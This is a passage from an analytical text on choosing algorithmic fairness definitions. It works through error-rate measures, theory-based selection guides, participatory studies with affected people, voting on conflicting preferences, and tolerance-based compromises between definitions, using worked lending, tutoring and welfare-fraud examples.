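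- "What you see is what you get" means that the data closely reflect the underlying qualities, so recorded differences between groups are real.
- "We're all equal" means that the groups are nearly identical in the underlying qualities, so recorded differences come from somewhere else, such as culturally loaded exam questions.

A college can also adopt "we're all equal" as a policy, and disregard real differences in preparation that come from applicants' schools.

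Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of rule. If the data are faithful, a college that makes similar decisions for similar records treats similar applicants similarly. If the groups are equal, a rule that gives them similar results avoids discrimination. If that assumption is wrong and the groups differ, equal results harm the better-qualified group, whose members get worse decisions than less qualified people in other groups. Binns notes in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that someone who trusts the data could also choose calibration instead of individual fairness. Calibration lets results differ between groups as much as their base rates do.

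Neither assumption fits the health care case. The cost data understated Black patients' needs, so the health system could not take the data at face value. The groups weren't equal either, since Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2. A health system that assumed equality and equalized selection rates would have cut the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7 percent to about 12 percent. The two assumptions are useful as extremes, but an organisation should look for evidence of how distorted its data are before adopting either.

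### What selection does to the person

Once the target is good enough, most guides turn to the effect of being selected. The toolkit in *Aequitas* (2018) comes with one called the Fairness Tree, which leads to false positives for punitive decisions and to false negatives for assistive ones. Each kind of error can be a share of two different totals, which gives four measures:

| | Share of people who got the same decision | Share of people with the same actual outcome |
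|---|---|---|
| Selection harms | False discovery rate: flagged people who don't have the outcome (1 − precision) | False positive rate: people without the outcome who get flagged |
| Selection helps | False omission rate: people passed over who do have the outcome | False negative rate: people with the outcome who get passed over |

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses a prison to illustrate the two error rates for punitive decisions. The false discovery rate resembles the proportion of people in jail who are innocent, and the false positive rate resembles the proportion of innocent people who are in jail. A tool can pass on one and fail on the other. COMPAS flags were more often wrong for women than for men, but *Aequitas* reports that the score passed on the false positive rate when the sexes were compared. Someone worried about being wrongly punished has most reason to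 care about the false positive rate. The false discovery rate matters more to someone already flagged, who wants a judge to know how often such flags are wrong.

Some of these measures are useless when a programme has few places. *Case Study* (2020) concerns a small programme that uses social services to prevent repeat misdemeanours. If a programme can take only a few of the people who need it, it passes over nearly everybody. Each group's false omission rate is then close to its base rate and can't be balanced across groups, and its false negative rate (FNR) is close to 100 percent. *Case Study* therefore compares recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Recall is 1 − FNR, so equal recall is equivalent to equality of opportunity.

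Knowing whether selection helps or harms doesn't always settle which error is worse. An operation helps a patient who needs it and can badly injure one who doesn't, which is why *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* suggests equalized odds for risky treatments. Officials may also misjudge how harmful an error is, and the people affected could correct them.

Equal error rates can still leave one group with more of the burden. The lender in the earlier example missed 20 percent of defaulters in each group. If it lends to everyone it doesn't flag, 100 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 40 of the 1,000 in group B get loans they can't repay. Where harm spreads through families and neighbourhoods, an organisation should also compare the number of errors per person in each group as a whole. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also count the investigations, delays, paperwork and appeals that a system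 shifts onto applicants, which error rates leave out.

### Tutoring places and fraud checks

Suppose a school district has 100 tutoring places and a model that predicts which pupils will fail mathematics. Without help, 300 of the 1,000 pupils in group A will fail, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. The exam is a reasonable target, provided teachers mark both groups alike. Tutoring helps pupils, places are scarce, and missing a pupil who will fail is worse than giving a place to one who would pass, so the Fairness Tree leads to equal recall.

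If 80 percent of places go to pupils who would otherwise fail, the district reaches 80 of the 500. Equal recall means reaching 16 percent of those pupils in each group, which takes 60 places for group A and 40 for group B. The district cannot equalize the false omission rate, because even if all 100 places went to pupils in group A who would otherwise fail, 22 percent of the remaining pupils there would fail, compared with 20 percent in group B.

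Suppose a welfare office uses a model to choose claims for fraud checks and stops payments during each check. Groups A and B each have 10,000 claimants, and 4 percent of group A and 2 percent of group B are committing fraud. A check harms an honest claimant, so following the tree leads to a definition based on false positives. In both groups, the model catches half of the fraud and flags 5 percent of honest claimants.

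| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Honest claims flagged | 480 | 490 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | 71% | 83% |

The model meets the false positive rate definition but has a gap in the false discovery rate. To close that gap without catching less fraud, the office could flag only 240 honest claimants in group B. Honest claimants in group A would then be twice as likely to face a check as those in group B. Since the definition is meant to protect honest claimants, the false positive rate is the better choice here. Amsterdam had to make a similar decision for its welfare screening model.

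| Question | Tutoring places | Fraud checks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target sound? | Probably, if marking is fair | Doubtful, because it depends on who was checked before |
| Does selection help or harm? | Helps | Harms honest claimants |
| Which error costs the person more? | Missing a pupil who will fail | Flagging an honest claimant |
| Are places limited? | Yes, 100 for 500 pupils | Staff time limits the number of checks |
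| Result | Equal recall | Equal false positive rates |

Swapping the two definitions shows how much the choice depends on the use. If the welfare office required equal recall, people committing fraud would be equally likely to be caught in each group, but this would do nothing for honest people. If the school district required equal false positive rates, pupils who don't need a tutor would be equally likely to get one in each group.

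The fraud result is also less reliable. Offices find fraud mostly by checking claims, so if past caseworkers checked group A more often, that may explain its higher recorded rate. Some people counted as honest may have committed fraud that went undetected, which would distort the false positive rate too. Before relying on either rate, the office should check a random sample of claims from each group.

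### Guides that start from a goal or a theory of justice

*Machine learning fairness notions*, the 2020 survey by Karima Makhlouf and colleagues, has a decision diagram that matches fairness definitions to features of the use. These features include whether the recorded outcome is reliable, whether false positives or false negatives matter more, and whether regulations apply. Other guides begin with the organisation's goal. The first question in Boris Ruf and Marcin Detyniecki's decision tree is whether there is a policy of boosting an underprivileged group.

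Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, takes a bank through Ruf and Detyniecki's tree twice. The first time, the bank wants to improve an underprivileged group's access to credit in proportion to its size, and the tree leads to demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates. But simulations by Liu and colleagues show that equal approval rates can leave such a group worse off, because more of its members receive loans they can't afford. The second time, the bank has no policy of boosting the group, eventually learns who defaults, and worries most about unaffordable loans. The tree then leads to equal false positive rates. The bank had good intentions both times, but the tree includes nothing to alert it to the harm that the first choice could cause.

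Buijsman thinks a tree needs a theory behind it, and he uses the one developed by the political philosopher John Rawls. Under Rawls's difference principle, inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Buijsman derives these guidelines:

- For access to positions in society, as in hiring and education, use demographic parity, usually among people who are alike in legitimate respects, and check that it leaves people better off.
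- For everything else, focus on the error that does most damage to the welfare of the worst-off, and accept lower accuracy if they gain from it overall.

He concludes that in lending this error is a loan the borrower can't repay. In medical diagnosis, he expects it to be a missed disease, at least if doctors confirm a positive result before treatment. He also wants organisations to consider poor people as a separate group, whatever their race or sex.

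Lee (2019), in *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions*, tests three fairness definitions on credit risk and rejects the idea that any of them is universal. She proposes instead making trade-offs explicit, both between total benefit and inequality and between accuracy and interpretability. According to Buijsman, a later procedure by Lee, Floridi and Singh measures a lender's options by the total expected value of loans and by how often the lender rejects Black applicants.

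Buijsman objects that both of those indicators can improve while borrowers get poorer. He cites a study of US mortgages in which fairness methods raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494 and nearly closed the gap in approval rates, but the overall false positive rate rose by 362 percent. The new model looks like a clear success by Lee's indicators, but by Buijsman's its success depends on how many of the new borrowers would default and what that would cost them, which the study didn't report. He admits that his own preferred measure also has a loophole, because a bank can lower its false positives by refusing nearly everyone.

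Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, connects definitions to theories of justice more generally. The framework that he developed with colleagues treats a group fairness definition as the result of four choices:

1. How much a decision benefits or harms each person.
2. Which groups to compare.
3. Which people have an equal claim to the benefit.
4. What pattern the benefits should follow across the groups.

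Demographic parity treats selection as the benefit and assumes that everyone has an equal claim to it. Equality of opportunity restricts that claim to people with the outcome, such as pupils who need tutoring. Both definitions require equality, but the fourth choice allows other patterns. Suppose one policy approves 60 percent of qualified applicants in both groups, and another approves 65 percent in one group and 80 percent in the other. Strict equality favours the first policy, while a rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible favours the second. An organisation using this framework has to state what its preferred definition assumes, though the framework doesn't recommend a definition.

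### Why insurance leads to sufficiency

Insurance pricing is the clearest case in which a theory supports one particular definition. Baumann and Michele Loi made the argument in 2023, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp explain it in *Measuring the right thing* (2025). Insurance spreads costs among customers, a form of solidarity that comes in two kinds. In risk solidarity, people share costs equally whatever their risks, as in health insurance with a fixed premium. Most insurance, including car insurance, instead uses chance solidarity, in which people who face similar risks share the cost of bad luck.

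Suppose there are two equally large groups of drivers. Every driver in one has a 10 percent chance of a €10,000 accident this year, and every driver in the other has a 5 percent chance. Under chance solidarity the premiums are €1,000 and €500. The three families of definitions judge them as follows:

- Independence requires equal average premiums, here €750. The safer drivers would pay €250 more than their risk, so the insurer would have switched to risk solidarity.
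- Separation requires equal average premiums among drivers who had no accident, and likewise among drivers who had one. The premiums fail, even though everyone paid for their own risk. Separation sorts drivers by how their luck turned out, which the insurer couldn't know when it set the price.
- Sufficiency requires that drivers who pay the same premium cost the insurer the same on average, whichever group they belong to. The premiums pass.

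The argument is sound if chance solidarity is the right idea for the product, but it doesn't show that chance solidarity is the right idea. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that the least advantaged may be better off if others subsidize more of their risk, so Rawls's theory could lead to a different measure for the same policy. Sufficiency also doesn't determine which facts about drivers the insurer may use to estimate risk.

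### Justifying a measure in an impact assessment

An impact assessment is a document in which an organisation sets out the expected effects of a system. As with any longer checklist, listing every fairness measure in it leaves the choice open. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose arguing from the general idea of fairness to a specific measure:

1. State what fairness is supposed to achieve in this setting.
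2. Choose the particular understanding of fairness that does this best, and defend it against others.
3. Break that understanding into things that can be measured, and explain how much weight each gets.

One measure is often not enough. An employer that filled jobs by lottery would satisfy demographic parity but ignore merit, and most applicants would call that unfair. Assessing its hiring requires a second measure, such as whether the people it selects do the job well.

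The second step is the hardest. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge that Buijsman skipped it in his earlier paper, relying on Rawls's influence instead of arguing that Rawls's theory suits lending. They expect such arguments to remain difficult in practice and suggest that organisations at least publish which understanding of fairness they adopted and why. Ragnedda and Ruiu would start the record earlier, with who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. In the health care case, such a record would have forced someone to defend using cost as a measure of need.

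### How the same case gets different verdicts

The guides disagree. For the tutoring places, the Fairness Tree leads to equal recall. Buijsman's guidelines put education under access to positions, which points to demographic parity, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* also gives access to education as an example for that definition. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) argues for equalized odds. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) adds definitions that maximize the benefit to whoever is worst off when goods are scarce, as donor organs are, and a district might reasonably apply one of those to tutors.

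Under demographic parity, each group gets 50 places. If 80 percent of places again go to pupils who would fail, the district reaches 13 percent of those pupils in group A and 20 percent in group B. Much of the disagreement over which definition to use comes from doubts about the target. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* recommends demographic parity where people expect the records to be prejudiced and can't agree on the true outcome, whereas recall is meaningful only if the exam identifies the right pupils. A district that has decided whether the exam does this can rule out some of the recommendations.

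The choice of which outcome to call positive can also change whom a fairness definition protects. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines systems that predict which students need support, and treats "successful" as the positive outcome. A false positive is then a struggling student whom the system expects to do well. Equality of opportunity, which usually protects people in need of help, here protects successful students from unnecessary interventions. In lending, Buijsman's false positive is a loan that the borrower can't repay, but for a lender that flags likely defaulters, it is a rejected applicant who would have repaid. Two teams could both adopt "equal false positive rates" and protect different people. Spelling out the measure avoids this, for example as "among pupils who would fail, the share who don't get a place".

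A guide can also lead to the wrong definition when an organization describes its decision in a self-serving way. If the welfare office presents its checks as help with filling in forms correctly, the Fairness Tree leads to a measure based on false negatives, which leaves out honest claimants.

Even after a team has chosen a measure, it has to decide how to express the gap. Friedler and colleagues note that researchers use both ratios, as in the four-fifths rule, and differences. These invented results compare a tolerance of 10 percentage points with a minimum ratio of 0.8:

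| Measure | Rates in two groups | Difference | Smaller rate ÷ larger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants flagged | 2% and 1% | 1 point (passes) | 0.50 (fails) |
| Applicants approved for loans | 70% and 58% | 12 points (fails) | 0.83 (passes) |
| Pupils in need who get a place | 18% and 13% | 5 points (passes) | 0.72 (fails) |
| Pupils in need who don't get a place | 82% and 87% | 5 points (passes) | 0.94 (passes) |

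The last two rows describe the same pupils. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) uses ratios of recall because, with few places, even a very good model has a false negative rate near 100 percent. A ratio suits rare events, where a small difference can mean one group faces double the risk. A difference shows how many people are affected. For example, one percentage point is 100 people among 10,000 honest claimants. Before testing, an organisation should decide whether to use the ratio or the difference.

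Either way, small samples can cause false alarms, as they can under the four-fifths rule. Ferrara (2026) warns in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a fixed threshold can also miss real gaps in large groups.

None of these guides appears to have been tested with independent users to see whether they reach the same definition, or a better one than they would have chosen alone. The closest evidence is weaker. *Case Study* applies a selection framework to a real programme, but the framework's own designers applied it. Researchers piloted the bias checklist on hospital readmission models, which shows that people can fill it in. Buijsman cites research on how practitioners use fairness software and says this use is sometimes rather ad hoc. A useful trial would have several teams work separately on the same tutoring and fraud cases, then compare their definitions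 and the answers that led to them.

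## Asking the people affected

Every selection guide relies on a description of how a decision affects people, which the organisation usually writes. The people affected can correct that description, and they may have an idea of fairness that the organisation hasn't considered. Researchers have tried to learn what people consider fair by asking them to pick a definition, inferring one from their choices between cases or models, and helping them build their own measure.

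### Picking from a list

In the most direct method, an interviewer explains a few definitions with pictures and asks whether a fair system must meet each one and why. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* to study a risk score for reports of child abuse. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar score since 2016 to help staff decide which reports to investigate. The researchers interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each, using synthetic records based on the county's data. Each person judged three definitions for each of five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race, so each definition received 60 answers.

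| Definition | Answers in favour | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 67% | Accuracy should be high and even | Nobody should lower it for one group to match another |
| Demographic parity | 43% | Similar rates are a good goal | Some groups, such as infants, face more risk |
| Leaving the characteristic out | 42% | Using race could build in racism | Using race could help correct past bias |

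The percentages are shares of the answers given, not of the people interviewed. Support for demographic parity ranged from three people for the child's age to seven for the child's gender. The interviewers also described equalized odds as equal accuracy, which is hard to oppose. Some of its supporters opposed reducing accuracy for any group, although that may be the only way to equalize the error rates.

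The reasons people give are probably more useful than the vote totals. One student pointed out that fewer adults see children who are too young for school, so the number of reports could differ by age even if the amount of abuse did not. This concern is about the records, and a vote on definitions would not have revealed it.

### Inferring a definition from choices

People may endorse a principle but judge specific cases in ways that don't follow it, so researchers also ask about cases. Cheng and colleagues showed 12 participants 14 pairs of children and asked which child, if either, the system should put first. The participants agreed unanimously on one pair, in which one allegation was more serious. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five wanted equal treatment. Individual fairness requires a measure of how similar two people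 are. Answers like these could supply one, but these participants' answers would have produced several different measures.

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which of two equally accurate models was more discriminatory. The workers saw both models' predictions for ten invented people, along with each person's race, gender and actual outcome.

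A program started with four fairness definitions as equally likely explanations of a person's choices and updated the probabilities after each answer. For example, if an answer has a 70 percent chance under demographic parity and a 40 percent chance under each of the other three, it raises the probability of demographic parity from 25 to 37 percent. The program then picked the pair of models that would best separate the remaining explanations. In simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough, compared with at least 600 random ones.

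Demographic parity matched the answers of 80 of 100 people in a scenario about predicting crime and 73 of 100 in one about skin cancer. The researchers had expected equal error rates to match the most people for crime, but the four candidates did not include equal false positive rates, which ProPublica had emphasised. Counting flags is also easier than working out error rates, so the researchers ran a smaller test that displayed the gap on each measure. Demographic parity then matched 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The way the screen presented the models may therefore partly explain the original cancer result.

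In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues showed people that equal accuracy for men and women could mean lower accuracy for both. One model was correct for 99 percent of men and 89 percent of women, and another was correct for 86 percent of both. People gave more weight to accuracy when the models predicted skin cancer than when they predicted the severity of flu.

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people favoured a different rule in lending. They asked 200 people how fairly a loan officer had divided $50,000 between two applicants. The officer could give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70 and 40 percent, the proportional split is about $31,800 and $18,200. Participants rated the proportional split fairer than an equal one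 for all four pairs of rates in the study. Saxena and colleagues call this rule "calibrated fairness", but it is unrelated to calibration within groups.

In a second experiment, 1,800 participants also saw the applicants' race. When the repayment rates were 70 and 40 percent, participants rated an equal split as fairer than giving all the money to the applicant with the higher rate only if that applicant was white. The researchers interpret this as support for affirmative action. The proportional rule is of limited use to most lenders, who approve or reject each applicant and don't divide one loan between two.

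Choices between cases can also train a model of one person's judgment. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such models with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand, and 20 percent of the recipients got 70 percent of the donations. The researchers asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations how to balance need against travel time:

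1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, given facts such as the travel time and the local poverty rate.
2. A program learned how much weight the person gave to each fact.
3. The person wrote a scoring rule by hand, and could then answer more questions to retrain the learned model.
4. The person compared the learned model with the handwritten rule and chose the better representation of their views.

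For example, someone's weights might be 0.6 for poverty and −0.4 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A recipient with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel time of 0.5 scores 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28. A closer recipient in a richer area, with values of 0.3 and 0.1, scores 0.14 and ranks lower.

Ten of the 15 people who finished chose their learned model. The learned models predicted between 56 and 94 percent of a person's answers to 50 new questions, so some represented people poorly. The method also affected which preferences people expressed. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared recipients. An organisation that uses both methods can ask people about such differences before using their answers.

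### Building a measure

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 people with no AI training to do most of an auditor's job. The participants examined a model, built from 1,000 German loan records, that rates credit as good or bad. In individual sessions of nearly two hours, they chose which of the 20 recorded characteristics to check for unfairness and ranked them. They then picked a measure for each from a list of eight or described their own, set the largest unfairness they would accept, and reconsidered their ranking. The researchers didn't tell them how the model would rate them personally, because people tend to see a system as fairer when it favours them.

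The participants produced 128 pairs of a characteristic and a measure:

| Measure | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A measure of their own | 28 |
| Equality of opportunity | 20 |
| Equal selection rates among people alike in legitimate respects | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Equal false positive rates | 2 |
| Equal precision | 1 |
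| Demographic parity | 0 |

Only six people used the same measure for every characteristic. The others often chose counterfactual fairness for age and equalized odds for foreign worker status. Gender and foreign worker status were the most popular characteristics, with 21 people each. Participants also considered characteristics that discrimination law does not protect, and 15 wanted to check whether having a telephone number on file affected the result. Most of the measures participants devised combined existing ones.

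Counterfactual fairness was popular in this study, but the version participants saw differs from Kusner and colleagues' definition, which requires a causal model. The study's version only changes one entry in the record and leaves the rest alone, so any model that ignores that entry passes. The car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example would therefore pass despite its unfair prices. Participants who chose this measure wanted irrelevant facts to make no difference, which is close to wanting the model not to use them.

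Their limits on unfairness were strict, averaging 6 percent for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2 percent for equalized odds by foreign worker status. Luo and colleagues contrast these with the 10 or 20 percent that experts commonly allow. The comparison is loose, because the 20 percent comes from the four-fifths rule, which limits a ratio between selection rates. Even so, if a lender approves 70 percent of one group, that rule permits a gap of 14 percentage points.

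Such strict limits may be impossible to check. The test data covered 200 applicants. If they split evenly into two groups with approval rates near 70 percent, the margin of error on the gap between those rates is about plus or minus 13 percentage points. The interface also could not show how many loans or how much accuracy would be lost under a stricter limit. Before adopting participants' limits, an organisation should show them those losses and ask again.

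Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, let 18 people start from their own words. The researchers asked what fairness meant to them, explained eight standard measures, and helped them turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could test on the same German credit data. When the interface couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote code for it during the session. The participants created 47 criteria:

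| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about what the model may use | 18 | Leave out gender, foreign worker status and telephone |
| One standard measure | 15 | Equality of opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Several standard measures joined by "and" | 8 | Changing an applicant's gender changes nothing, and men and women get good ratings at equal rates |
| A new measure of outcomes | 6 | A limit on the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model rates as bad |

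The participant in the third row started from a worry about historical bias against women. They first said that two people who differed only in gender should get the same prediction, then added a requirement of equal rates. A model that ignores gender meets the first requirement but can fail the second if it uses savings or employment and these differ between men and women. Someone has to point out such conflicts to participants, who can then decide which requirement matters more. Seeing the standard measures before writing their criteria may also have influenced the participants, although the researchers' pilot sessions suggested otherwise.

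### Why the studies found different favourites

Participants in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments clearly favoured demographic parity, but none of the 26 people in the credit study chose it. The studies differed in their settings and in the options they offered. Srivastava and colleagues' participants, who were Mechanical Turk workers, could not choose a measure about individuals. The credit study offered two such measures, and participants chose them 49 times out of 128.

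The format can also exclude a notion of fairness. The credit study began with 30 people, but its analysis left out four because they judged fairness by which facts the model should use. In the other credit study, participants could write rules of that kind, and 12 of the 18 did. An organisation that offers people only a choice of group definitions may never hear that it shouldn't be using a particular fact at all, which is probably the most common complaint.

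### Combining answers that conflict

*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) distinguishes social choice, which combines individual preferences mathematically, from participatory democracy, which involves people in making the decision. Voting is the usual form of social choice, but even a small vote can fail to produce a winner. Suppose a welfare office asks a claimant, a caseworker and an auditor to rank three definitions for its fraud checks:

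| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Equal false positive rates | Demographic parity | Predictive parity |
| Caseworker | Demographic parity | Predictive parity | Equal false positive rates |
| Auditor | Predictive parity | Equal false positive rates | Demographic parity |

Two of the three prefer equal false positive rates to demographic parity, two prefer demographic parity to predictive parity, and two prefer predictive parity to equal false positive rates. So whichever definition the office adopts, most of the group would prefer a different one. If the office holds two rounds of voting, the order determines the result. If the first round is between demographic parity and predictive parity, equal false positive rates wins the second. If the first round is between equal false positive rates and demographic parity, predictive parity wins the second.

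The food charity project used the Borda rule, which gives points for each position in a ranking. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Here every definition gets three points, so they tie. In other cases one definition wins, but which one can depend on which losing options are on the list. Suppose three people prefer equal false positive rates to demographic parity and two prefer the reverse. Equal false positive rates win by three votes to two. The office then adds predictive parity, which the three people rank last and the other two rank second. Demographic parity now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed their mind about the original two options.

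Giving some voters more weight can break a tie. If the claimant's ballot counts double in the three-person example, equal false positive rates win with five points, and the other two definitions get four and three. But someone then has to choose the weights. Lee and colleagues asked their participants to do this. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. They favoured the staff because the staff knew the whole operation. In a welfare office, the same reasoning would give most of the power to the people whose decisions are in question.

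The researchers then used the individual models to vote on 1,760 past donations. Compared with what staff had done, the combined algorithm doubled the number of donations to the median recipient, from two to four, and sent more food to poorer areas. The median trip fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. This was a simulation, so it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips, but it suggests that a vote among people with different priorities can produce a workable rule.

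An organisation can also weight the definitions and train a model on the combination, within the limits that the impossibility results set. Tolerances are easier to settle than definitions because they lie on a single scale. If five people want tolerances of 1, 5, 5, 10 and 40 percent, the median is 5 percent, but the average is about 12 percent, mostly because one person wants 40. If everyone prefers tolerances closer to their own, no other tolerance can beat the median in a majority vote.

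Deliberation can resolve disagreements that rest on mistaken beliefs. Staff at the food charity assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but learned from the volunteers' models that many did not. Discussion takes time, though, and Luo and colleagues warn that negotiating directly over measures is hard with many people and can end in deadlock.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a process for allocating public money that combines these methods. Participants review the proposals at home, vote individually, and decide together how much weight the allocation algorithm should give to individual votes and to shared values. Each person then gets a receipt showing how the algorithm spent their share of the budget. An office choosing a fairness definition can follow a similar order, though it can't divide the result the way it would money. People would discuss the likely harms, rank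 the definitions privately, and settle any remaining disagreement by a voting rule agreed on beforehand.

### Objections to participation

The detailed interview studies have small, unrepresentative samples. Of the 30 people recruited for the 2026 credit study, 29 had a university degree. The food charity's participants were nearly all white, and none were clients who ate the food. The researchers explain that clients rarely knew how donations reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Larger samples can also be unrepresentative. The Mechanical Turk workers in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments were younger and more liberal than the US population.

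Whom an organisation should ask depends on what it wants to learn. Twelve interviews can reveal a harm that nobody had considered, but finding out what most people think requires a random sample of the people the system will score. To learn about harms, the organisation should look for people whom similar systems have wrongly flagged or rejected, even if they are a tiny share of the population. Participants also need time to understand the choice. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) warns that poorly informed voters can give inconsistent answers, which lead to poor models of their views.

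Confident speakers, officials and experts can also dominate a discussion. A staff member at the food charity suspected that she had misjudged volunteers because "you end up hearing from the people who care". Having participants rank the options privately before a meeting gives the quieter ones a record of what they thought. Separate sessions for claimants and officials can help too, especially when the officials control the claimants' payments. The organisation can still dominate through its choice of options, so people need to be able to add their own.

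Critics also object that organisations consult people without giving them any power. According to *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), current practice lacks a shared set of principles, so a project can call itself participatory whatever its participants are allowed to decide. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes building AI systems from parts that many people contribute, but acknowledges that its own systems were assembled and run centrally, and presents collective governance as something others could add. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people may tire of taking part if repeated consultation produces no tangible result.

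The best reply is for an organisation to state in advance which choices participants will make, which they will only advise on, and when it will respond. People who are only asked for advice can then decide whether giving it is worth their time. The food charity's software went a little further by showing the dispatcher how each group had ranked every suggested recipient, so staff would at least know when they were overruling volunteers or recipients.

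The hardest objection is that a majority can vote against protecting a minority. If 10 of 100 panel members belong to the group that a system wrongly flags most often, they can all vote for equal false positive rates and still lose by 90 to 10. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in a given context. That makes popular opinion the standard, although popular opinion can rest on prejudice or bad data. In the child maltreatment interviews, for instance, one participant wanted high-risk predictions to match the demographic records of past victims. The researchers warned that this could reinforce historical injustice.

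If the people affected vote on which fairness definition to use, discrimination law still prevents some outcomes. An organisation can also report each group's preferences separately and require a majority within the group that bears most of the errors. This veto can lead to deadlock, since two groups may each block the other's choice. Participants' reports about harm deserve weight even when their preferred definition loses, because a vote can't determine how a fraud check affects someone's income.

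### What an invitation must allow

People can't discuss whether a system should exist if the organisation asks them only how to make it fair. Cheng and colleagues let participants say they were uncomfortable with using an algorithm in certain cases, but described such comments as feedback that could inform retraining. Retraining doesn't resolve an objection to the tool itself. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young argues for starting with the problems that affected communities identify, which may not call for a predictive model.

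An invitation to take part should therefore let people:

- question the target, the data and the organisation's description of the harms, before discussing definitions;
- see how many people in each group every option would affect, and what it would cost;
- propose a measure or a rule that isn't on the list;
- take part with pay, and without risk to their benefits, loan or job;
- reject the system, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with the city's welfare screening model, and receive a public answer.

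People also need the chance to refuse while refusal can still affect the decision. Once an organisation has signed a contract, trained a model and announced a launch date, it has strong reasons to treat every objection as a request to adjust the system. It should first ask them when it has only a problem and a proposal, and ask again when it has test results. If it goes ahead against the participants' wishes, it should publish their objections alongside its reasons.

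People sometimes organise or object without waiting to be consulted. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives the example of Turkopticon, a tool that Mechanical Turk workers use to evaluate the employers who post tasks there. In Boston, the city had software to set school start times that would reduce racial disparities, but Lee and colleagues report that its developers had overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. After a public backlash, the city did not adopt the schedule.

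## Building a compromise between definitions into a model

People who help choose a fairness definition may decide that two or three definitions matter and refuse to give any up. Developers can then look for a model that at least partly satisfies each one. They can accept small gaps on every measure, keep one definition in full and relax another, apply one definition to the score and another to the decision, or train the model on a weighted mixture of the definitions.

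### How much a tolerance allows

The impossibility results rule out exact equality, which few organisations need. Suppose 50 percent of a lender's applicants in group A and 40 percent in group B will default. The lender accepts gaps of up to five percentage points in the false positive rate, the false negative rate and precision. The table compares three ways of treating group B.

| | Group A | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal precision and FNR | Group B, compromise |
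|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 13.3% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 72.7% | 80% | 75.8% |
| Largest gap from group A | | 7.3 points | 6.7 points | 4.2 points |

The compromise spreads the disparity between groups across the false positive rate and precision, which keeps the gap under five points on every measure the lender listed. But the tolerance doesn't apply to other measures. The model would still flag 50 percent of group A and 42 percent of group B, and among unflagged applicants, 20 percent in group A and 14 percent in group B would default.

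Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, call the set of all combinations within the tolerances the fairness region. They first work it out for accuracy instead of precision, because the algebra is simpler. A group's accuracy is 1 − *p* × FNR − (1 − *p*) × FPR. Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's and rearranging gives their governing equation:

FNR₁ = FPR₁ − [*a* + *p*₂*n* + (1 − *p*₂)*f*] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

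Here *a*, *n* and *f* are the gaps in accuracy, FNR and FPR, each calculated as the second group's figure minus the first's. (Bell and colleagues print *a* with the opposite sign, which doesn't change the region because a tolerance applies in both directions.)

If no gap may exceed γ, the expression in square brackets can't exceed 2γ. The first group's two error rates can then differ by at most 2γ/*d*, where *d* is the gap in base rates. When *d* is at least 2γ, the share of all FPR and FNR combinations within this limit is 4γ/*d* − 4γ²/*d*². With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the share is 75 percent when base rates are 20 points apart and 100 percent when they are 10 points apart.

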